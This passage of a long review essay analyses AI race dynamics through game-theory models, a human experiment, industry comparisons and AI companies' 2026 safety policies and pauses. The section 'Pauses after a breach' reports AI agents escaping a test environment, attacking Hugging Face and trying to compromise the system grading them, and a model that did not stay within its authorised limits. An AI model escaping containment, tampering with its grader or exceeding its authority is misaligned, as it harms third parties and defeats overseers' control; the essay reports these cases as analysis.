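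This supports the idea that firms could restrain themselves through pledges if someone enforces them. But a firm whose risks fall mainly on the public can refuse to sign, and a regulator concerned with social welfare would have the strongest reason to bind that firm.

### Firms with many connections

In the models so far, any player can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places players on networks where they race against, and copy, only their neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks where a few hubs have far more neighbours than the rest, unsafe play became much less common in short races at risk levels where players do better if everyone plays safe.

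The best-connected players, or hubs, tend towards safety in these races, and other players copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some hubs always play safe. A small number of these hubs substantially reduced unsafe play where safe play earned more, and had less effect where it did not. In long races, making only the largest hub always play safe, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

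These results may not justify regulating only the most influential firms. Hubs are influential here largely because they take part in more races and add up the payoffs from all of them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's total by its number of neighbours, the results were close to those on a grid. If a handful of frontier firms all compete with each other, none of them is a hub in this sense.

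### Testing the game on people

These simulations cannot establish how people behave under competition, because real firms do not copy each other over thousands of races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives more direct evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

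Each person played a company in a race against one other participant. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. After every round, each player could see the other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. Unlike in the original game, only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, which cost that player everything earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and applied in full only to a player who had been unsafe in every round. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who was unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent risk. Participants were paid £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn a bonus of up to £5 from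 the race and a separate gamble.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. The data did not support it. From the second round on, players chose unsafe 56.4 percent of the time at the higher risk and 55.8 percent at the lower, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. With 105 people in one group and 136 in the other, the experiment could still have missed a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The data also did not support a second registered prediction, that people who chose riskier gambles would play less safely.

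After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than either of the other groups. This comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups, because the researchers recruited the three groups at different times. South Africans made up 69 percent of the low-risk group but 23 percent of the group at 60 percent risk. Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of risk is no longer statistically significant.

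### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han's findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 people, carried out after the registered predictions had failed. Most clearly, players were more likely to choose unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simpler version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to about 70 percent.

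The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. In the fuller model, the odds increase by about 90 percent for a player whose own last move was safe. The researchers had registered a type of model that gives each pair of players its own baseline. In that model, the increase is 33 percent, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34 percent, which would increase a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to 57 percent. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only in one version of the analysis. Without an adjustment for players' first moves, the p-value is 0.113. In simpler versions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe, but the difference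 was not statistically significant.

Part of the difficulty is that unsafe choices put a player ahead, so a leader may have been inclined to take risks from the start. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows what caused a player's next choice. The finding about laggards fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction for some races but is too fragile to confirm it.

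An evolutionary version of the experiment's game predicts a much sharper response to risk than people showed. With fairly strong imitation, it predicts unsafe play 98 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent, but only about 2 percent at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the overall pattern only by making imitation very weak and random changes more frequent. At the best-fitting imitation strength, a player copies someone who earned 10 units more only 52 percent of the time. The fitted model therefore explains little about why people chose as they did.

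### From volunteers to companies

All three groups faced a rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment did not measure the effect of competition. To measure it, Fernández Domingos and Han would have needed a group that developed the technology alone, or one that shared the prize equally. Their data do not fully support their advice to concentrate on reducing competitive pressure.

Because the setback is private, a player can also avoid it by coming second. Firms would not have that protection in a shared catastrophe. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player is always unsafe. If the other plays safe in the first round and then copies its opponent, it stays half a step behind for the rest of the race. It loses the prize but avoids any setback, and can expect to earn 16.6 units. If it were unsafe from the first round, it would tie and could expect only 6.8.

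A shared catastrophe might make people more careful, since provoking a rival would then endanger them too, or less careful, since their own caution would no longer keep them safe. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

A volunteer who treats a £2 prize as a game may take risks that a manager responsible for a company would not. But managers also face pressures that the volunteers did not, such as investors who expect growth and the possibility of bankruptcy. The volunteers were anonymous and could not talk to their rivals or make agreements, whereas executives can make public promises and have reputations to protect.

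The tendency to copy a rival is the result most likely to carry over to firms, because experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas also find it. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium depends on firms responding to each other in this way. But copying can also sustain a race once someone starts it, and people in this experiment chose the unsafe option more than half the time at every level of risk.

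### Role-play and language models

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, can include more of what the experiment left out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from games that facilitators ran, about half of them without pay. The game now belongs to a British charity that develops such exercises to explore AI futures and raise awareness of AI's risks. Players can make moves that nobody thought to include in a table of payoffs. The games are weaker evidence of what firms would do than the experiment is, since players have no money at stake and may behave as they think the story requires.

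Researchers have also asked language models to play the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a pilot test of a Qwen model set to give its most likely answer each time. When the instructions described a technology race, the model made no unsafe choices at any of the three risk levels. Under other stories with the same rules and payoffs, its share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about 33 percent. The wording could therefore matter more than the risk. The human volunteers, who also read about a technology race, made unsafe choices 56 to 64 percent of the time, so this model would have been a poor substitute for them.

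*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gives language models the roles of regulators, developers and users. The regulators and developers were more likely to behave well when users trusted them fully. This contrasts with Askell and colleagues' account of drug makers, whose customers keep them careful by refusing to buy unsafe products. But language models may reward trust in a story because they have learned how people write about it, and a real company might treat customers who never check differently.

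## Checking the assumptions against the AI market and other industries

Games with volunteers or language models show how players respond to a set of rules, but not whether AI companies face those rules. The table lists the assumptions that most affect the economic models' results, and how each result changes if the assumption is false.

| Assumption | How it could be false | Effect on the race |
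|---|---|---|
| Being first brings a large prize | A follower earns almost as much as the leader | Weaker. In Gan's main case, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent if arriving early does not help to win the prize |
| Safety work costs speed | Firms can be safer without falling behind | Less dangerous, though not necessarily slower |
| A catastrophe hurts every firm equally | The firm responsible loses most | Weaker, because a firm is better off letting a rival take the risk |
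| | The public bears nearly all the loss | Stronger, because firms lose their selfish reason for caution |
| Firms agree about the risk | One firm is much more optimistic | Stronger, because its rivals cannot deter it |
| Firms can see each other's progress | Progress stays hidden until release | Usually stronger, because a secret sprint pays. In some one-shot races, secrecy is safer |
| Firms are few | Many firms compete | Usually stronger, though in Polborn's model players become more careful as their number rises above two |

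Evidence from markets bears mainly on the first two assumptions.

### Short leads and large prizes

Benchmark scores can show how many months a rival, or an open-weight model, takes to match the leading model. A short gap leaves the leader less room to be careful, though it may also suggest that being first is worth little.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and falls as the loser earns more. With a lead of 0.2 and a loser that gets nothing, safety is 0.2. If faster imitation then halves the lead, safety falls to 0.1 if the loser still gets nothing, stays at 0.2 if the loser can now earn half as much as the winner, and rises to 0.4 if it can earn three quarters as much. Faster imitation therefore makes the race safer only if the loser's profit rises enough to offset the shorter lead.

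Release dates may also misrepresent the lead, because firms can make hidden internal progress, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. One firm could be far ahead of another in unreleased work even if their products are equally good.

An accurate measure of the lead is not enough to work out its value, which also depends on whether customers stay after the rival catches up. Suppose two firms each take in 50 a month. One releases a better model and takes in 60 a month, while its rival takes in 40 until it catches up four months later. If the customers who switched then go back, the four-month lead was worth 40. If they stay for good, and the firm discounts future revenue at 1 percent a month, the same lead was worth about 1,000.

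Tracking what customers do when a new firm takes the lead would help distinguish a small prize from a fierce contest. If a firm that falls behind keeps nearly all its customers, the prize is small. If customers move to whichever model is best and return just as easily, no single lead is worth much, but firms have to compete for the same customers again with every release. If customers leave and stay away, a lead of a few months can be worth years of profit. Total revenue isn't enough to identify which case holds, because in a growing market a firm may lose customers to a rival and still sell more every month.

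A follower's spending on catching up is another clue to how much it expects to lose by staying behind. A firm that doubles its spending to close the gap presumably expects to lose a great deal, while one that copies published methods cheaply may not mind being second for a while.

The race models assume the size of the prize, but Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured it directly for races in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Winners receive more attention, but a team that a rival beats to publication is only 2.6 percent less likely to publish its own work. Publication is only part of a scientist's reward, but the winner is far from taking everything. A later study of the same field shows that researchers still rush.

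### Safety work that costs money but not time

Safety work can delay a release, cost money or make a product less useful. In the one-shot race models, it slows a firm down. In "Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment", Tsoy assumes that safety work costs only money. The work consists of collecting data and training the AI model on them, and its cost rises in proportion to the amount of data.

Safety training can make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Tsoy argues that a firm has already chosen the balance it wants between safety and usefulness, and that more data only helps it reach that balance. Tsoy does not test this modelling assumption. It fits some work, such as teaching a chatbot not to give legal advice, better than it fits weeks of testing on a finished system, which a firm cannot shorten simply by buying more data.

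If the assumption holds, a firm can be safer without arriving later, and the main question is who will pay for the work.

### What business customers pay for

In Tsoy's model, a provider first chooses how much safety training to give its language model. Each customer company then negotiates a fee, optionally adds its own safety training, and competes with the others for sales. One of Tsoy's examples of an accident is a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The more a company uses the language model, the more such accidents it pays for.

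More safety data reduce accidents, but with diminishing returns. In the simplest case, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents that training can prevent. A company then wants a total amount of safety data equal to

√(Ab/λ),

where b is the cost of accidents before any extra training, λ is the price of data, and A measures how much profit the company loses when its costs rise. If accidents become four times as costly, the company wants twice as much safety data. It counts what the provider has already done and makes up the difference.

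Competition affects A because a company with lower costs takes sales from its rivals, which benefits the company but not the industry as a whole. By Tsoy's formulas, two companies with very similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) each want 29 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. With five such companies, each wants 91 percent more.

This doesn't mean that more competition makes products safer. Each of the five companies sells less than each of the two, so it saves less by preventing accidents and wants about 20 percent less safety data. The two companies fall 6 percent short of the amount of safety data that would be best for profits and consumers together, while the five exceed it by 9 percent. This comparison leaves out harm to consumers that the companies don't pay for.

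The provider's safety work helps all its customers, so it would often be cheaper for the provider to do more of it. But the provider recovers only part of what its customers save through its fees. Suppose it recovers half, and quadrupling its data only doubles the protection it gives them. It then collects a quarter of the data that would maximise combined profit if it charges a flat subscription, and about an eighth if it charges five similar companies by the token. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates its own fee.

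If a model's provider does too little safety training, the finished products are no less safe as long as the customers who build them add training of their own. Making the products safe costs more, however, because each customer repeats work that the provider could have done once. The products become less safe only when customers add no training themselves. Strong competition between customers can then offset the provider's shortfall by making them willing to pay more for a safer model.

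Tsoy also considers several rival providers. Competition between them lowers fees but leaves safety work unchanged, as long as switching is costly enough for providers to earn something. An open-weight model has the same effect if customers use it only as a threat in negotiations. If they adopt it, safety generally falls, because they lose the training a provider would have done for all of them. An open-weight model close behind the leader could therefore shrink the leader's prize without making the leader's product less safe. But no provider in this model gains by arriving early, so the result does not show how close rivals affect a race.

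Moving liability from customers to the provider has no effect on safety either, since the provider passes the cost on in higher fees. Additional liability increases safety work if training can prevent most accidents. If most are unavoidable, it mainly makes the technology less profitable, so firms do less safety work.

### Dangers that buyers do not notice

Buyers have much less reason to pay for protection from a catastrophe, which Tsoy's model leaves out, even if it would ruin them.

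Suppose chatbot errors cost a company £1 million a year, and a safer model would halve them. The company would pay up to £500,000 a year more for that model. Suppose the provider could also cut the annual probability of a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, and a catastrophe would cost the company £100 million. That reduction is worth £100,000 a year to the company, but the company benefits from it whether it pays or not. If it is one of 10,000 equal customers, its purchase accounts for a ten-thousandth of the provider's incentive to reduce the risk, so the extra protection adds about £10 a year to what it would pay.

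Some safety work, such as training a model to refuse to help with crimes, protects a customer's reputation and might also prevent a disaster. But a customer would see no difference in its chatbot if the provider took more care to contain new systems during internal tests. A provider that responds only to its customers could therefore sell a steadily more reliable product while the risk of catastrophe grew.

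### Rushing to be first

The AI market does not yet offer a comparison between similar work done under more and less competition, but other industries can. Structural biology is well suited to this because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records an objective score for how well each published structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They call this prediction its potential.

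They compared structures at the 90th percentile of this scale with structures at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be part of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Scientists did worse work on the most important proteins because those proteins attracted more competitors.

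Hill and Stein's evidence suggests that the poor quality isn't just a result of important proteins being harder to study. Controlling for complexity barely changed the result. They also looked at federally funded groups whose mission is to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups have less reason to race, because only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other structures. Difficulty should have affected their work just as much, but the link between a protein's potential and poor quality was weaker for these groups.

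In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. The survey covered several sciences, which suggests the effect is not limited to protein research.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually only by repeating the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein's main estimate of the total cost is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Nobody could repair a catastrophe this way, so rushing could do much more damage in AI even if firms rushed no more than scientists do.

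### When an accident stops production

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety improved after the sales.

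In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) reports fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less exposure of workers to radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Output rose sharply at the same time (by 10 percentage points, according to a study she cites), which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

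Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor was very profitable in a competitive market, so its owner lost a lot of money when a safety problem forced it to shut down. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose. Better maintenance therefore paid for itself in competitive markets, and owners there hardly faced the choice between speed and safety that drives the race models.

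But the improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that competition made the reactors less safe.

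Hausman also warns that nobody can directly measure the risk of a nuclear disaster, which is the risk that matters most. Limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent such a disaster. The result depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise the owner could keep its profits despite a safety problem. The result might not hold for a plant about to close for good, whose owner has few future profits to protect. An AI company close to bankruptcy would be in a similar position.

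### When customers prefer a lenient test

Competition can also lower standards when this benefits customers and harms other people. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of a test. Garages therefore compete on service, and drivers mainly want to pass. A driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

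*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals nearby, controlling for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. That amounts to passing a little over 1 percent of the cars that would otherwise fail.

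Several details suggest that competition caused the leniency, although this is not a randomised experiment. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. New garages, which need to win customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones. Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but the effect was close to zero for newer cars, which faced a stricter test.

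*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found much larger effects in Chile. It used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study what happened when the government let a new firm into a local market. Emissions test pass rates at the existing firms rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, which roughly halved the share of cars they failed. The increase was largest where there had been only one firm, and further entrants added little.

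Barahona and colleagues argue that this explains the small effect in New York, where garages had long been competing and most of the damage had already happened. They also found almost no effect when they applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, which has many competitors. A study of how AI firms respond to one more rival could mislead in the same way, because the second firm's arrival may have mattered far more than the fifth's.

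The Chilean inspections also show the difference between dangers that customers notice and those they don't. Firms became more lenient about both mechanical safety and emissions. Air pollution in the affected markets rose by about 20 percent, but traffic accidents did not increase. One explanation Barahona and colleagues offer is that drivers learn about faults such as bad brakes even when the car passes, and repair them or drive more carefully. Drivers have no such reason to reduce the exhaust fumes that other people breathe. The effect on pollution is surprisingly large, since an earlier study in California found that repairs after failed tests had no measurable effect on air quality.

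### Which industry resembles AI most

The studies reach different results mainly because different people pay for poor quality.

| | Structural biology | Nuclear power | Emissions tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of competition | Faster, poorer work | No measurable harm, perhaps fewer incidents | More lenient tests |
| Who pays for poor quality | Mostly later researchers | The owner, when the plant shuts down | People who breathe the air |
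| What limits the harm | Others can repeat the work | A regulator can close the plant | Harder tests and, in Chile, a single tester |

Structural biology resembles the development of frontier AI most closely. Competitors work in secret, extra time improves the result, and whoever finishes first gains most. The two differ in that scientists seek credit rather than profit, and a poor protein structure seldom harms anyone outside the field. A company that releases an unsafe model could harm many outsiders, which gives it even less reason to take as much time as society would want.

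Nuclear power is a better guide to AI's everyday reliability than to its rarer dangers. An AI company whose service keeps failing will lose revenue, much as a reactor's owner does during a shutdown. The same reasoning would apply to rarer dangers only if someone had the authority to stop an AI company's operations when inspectors found a hazard, before any disaster occurred.

Emissions testing is the closest parallel to private auditing of AI systems. If developers can choose their auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to one testing firm, chosen by competitive tender, or assigning drivers to particular stations and charging them to switch. Assigning auditors to AI developers would apply the same principle. The results for newer cars in New York suggest that making the test harder to manipulate could also help.

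No study of these industries tests whether a shared catastrophe makes rivals hold back, because a careless garage or laboratory does not threaten to destroy its competitors. Chile offers a partial test of whether two firms can restrain each other. In Barahona and colleagues' model of two competitors, each does best by copying the other, so both test honestly or both cheat. They share the same customers either way, and cheating puts their licences at risk, so they have good reason to settle on honesty. But actual pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened. Even two firms that would both benefit from restraint may therefore fail to achieve it.

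## How AI companies and governments have behaved

Unlike the testing stations in Chile, the leading AI companies have said publicly that they want to restrain each other. They have also written safety policies, paused training and asked for new laws. This conduct supports the more hopeful models only if the companies acted out of fear of a shared catastrophe, but other motives can lead to the same actions. The table shows how to distinguish these motives.

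| Motive | What the firm would do | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost, such as lawsuits or an unusable product | Fix the problem that hurt it, then return to full speed | It stays slow after the repair |
| Fear of a shared catastrophe | Slow down even without an accident of its own, and more readily if rivals do too | It speeds up where nobody can see |
| Expected regulation | Adopt the measures a likely law would contain | It keeps them after the law fails |
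| Publicity | Announce cheap measures when investors or voters are watching | It makes expensive sacrifices in private |

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause.

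In theory, such a clause could discourage a race. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace because each expects the other to race if it breaks away, and OpenAI's clause resembles that threat. But a threat deters a rival only if carrying it out would hurt the rival. If OpenAI remains the more careful firm and adds little to the overall risk, the clause is safer, but a reckless rival has little reason to fear it. The clause therefore works mainly as protection against falling behind. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see when it uses the clause and how large the adjustment is.

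OpenAI, by contrast, promises in its charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would amount to very low enmity. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, so a rival can't rely on the promise when it chooses how careful to be.

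In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause.

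Anthropic's reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

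Anthropic now makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it loses its significant lead.
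- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic promises that when it is ahead, it will use its lead to improve safety, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It also promises to match careful competitors, as a player in a stag hunt would, but only with strong evidence that every one of them is being careful. If two firms both adopted this rule, each could wait for evidence about the other, and neither would have to act first.

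The models predict the greatest danger in a close race with at least one careless firm. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in that situation, although it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. This supports the view that a firm will not bind itself alone. It reveals less about Anthropic's motives, because a company could write this policy either to protect the public by staying influential or to protect its profits. If Anthropic gained a clear lead, its motives would affect how long it delayed. A profit-seeking firm would delay only as long as the added safety was worth more to it than the lost advantage, while a firm that counted harm to the public would delay longer.

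### Pauses after a breach

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced in August that it also kept many projects involving its new Astra models on hold until they met stricter security rules.

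Some of these precautions are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. With a fixed budget, OpenAI would have to do about 17 percent less of that work. If progress rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, it would be about 9 percent slower.

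In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters reported the same month that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

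The cost to OpenAI itself is enough to explain all of this. Another breach could bring lawsuits and investigations, and few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was like the owner of a nuclear plant who shuts down a faulty reactor. Its pauses therefore do not show whether it would slow down for a danger that fell mainly on other people.

OpenAI has complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A firm worried about its market share or a shared catastrophe would need to know this, but a firm that was only repairing its own product would not. To understand OpenAI's motives, it would help to know when each pause ended, when OpenAI finished the repairs, and whether news of a rival's progress came in between.

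### A delay without an accident

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026. In November, it postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until January. Private cost could explain the summer pause too, but it is a less obvious explanation for the November decision. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and control its behaviour better, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and called it "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026),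 a repost hostile to the company.

Gan's calibration gives a rough estimate of what delay costs a firm. In his main case, a firm that chooses to arrive a month later loses 2.75 percent of its value. Six weeks would cost 3.8 percent, or $38 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking stock market listings at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to the French technology site Clubic.

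Anthropic's investors do not seem to have expected such a loss. Its shares, which had started trading earlier in November, rose 5 percent on the day it disclosed the delay, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. But Amodei also wrote that day that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software more quickly, and shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell. One day's prices can't separate the effects of these disclosures, and a late training run need not delay every later model. Anthropic's customer numbers over the next year would be better evidence.

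Given the timing, publicity could also have been a motive. Anthropic had just listed its shares, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. It had released two new frontier models that same month, so the delay did not reduce its current sales. But Amodei said that further frontier releases would wait until the company was better at detecting misuse. OpenAI postponed its own listing until 2027, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, linked that delay to safety.

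Anthropic's staff transfers are harder to explain as publicity. The company has moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Those people would otherwise be making its products more capable. If they are still doing safety work after public attention fades, that will be better evidence of the company's concern than the announcement.

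Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google must have decided to train those models well before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases don't show that a rival speeds ahead when one firm holds back, which would contradict *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. A fair test would require the size and date of Google's next big training run, which outsiders can't see.

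### Calls to slow down together

Some AI researchers asked for coordination before their employers did. In July 2026, employees of several companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Around the same time, Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

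Signing a petition requires little sacrifice, but it still shows that some people who know the technology well think the hazard is high. Employees stand to lose their lives in a catastrophe, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only lost profits, so employees and firms could agree about the danger and still disagree about slowing down. Giving up a job is a greater sacrifice and so a stronger signal. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic did so in September with a dire warning about AI, shortly before the heads of the companies called for a slowdown.

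In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with other countries, including China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the blogger Alberto.

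The companies quickly matched each other on a measure that does not have to slow them down, and left limits on the pace of development to a later agreement. The models would predict this from firms that each want a slower industry but are afraid to slow down alone. However, firms that only wanted good publicity would do the same. Evaluators could help the firms restrain each other, but only if they are allowed to report hidden progress to rivals or a regulator.

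Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not endorse the call. He argued that AI companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers will never buy a dangerous product. Askell and colleagues gave the same explanation for why medicines are safe, and it may hold for faults that customers notice. But the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so no customer could have prevented it by refusing to buy the product. Zuckerberg's argument would be stronger if OpenAI's customers left because of the attack, since they would be punishing the company for carelessness outside its products too.

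On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a new plan. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI would measure the steps partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its results even though they are commercially sensitive.

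Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI points out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. In a stag hunt, a pledge can work without penalties, but only if each firm can tell whether the others are keeping it.

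In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators inside each company, and safety standards that become stricter as models improve. The law would let authorities stop a company from training or releasing a model. He also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

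Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days on its own. If a company produces a new frontier model every six months and does no capability research during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 33 to 49 percent. These figures are upper limits, since the company could continue its research with older models. Anthropic's own wait is shorter than the one it would accept for everyone, which is the direction Gan's model predicts.

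Expected regulation may also partly explain Amodei's position. Legislation has largely stalled in the United States, but Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for a bill on AI, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A company that already has evaluators and a waiting period would comply with a law requiring them more easily than its rivals would. But Amodei told a Senate committee as early as 2023 that AI developers should face testing and audits, so the coming change in Congress cannot explain his whole position. It would be informative to see whether Anthropic supports a bill that would burden it more than its rivals, for instance by making it wait when it is ahead.

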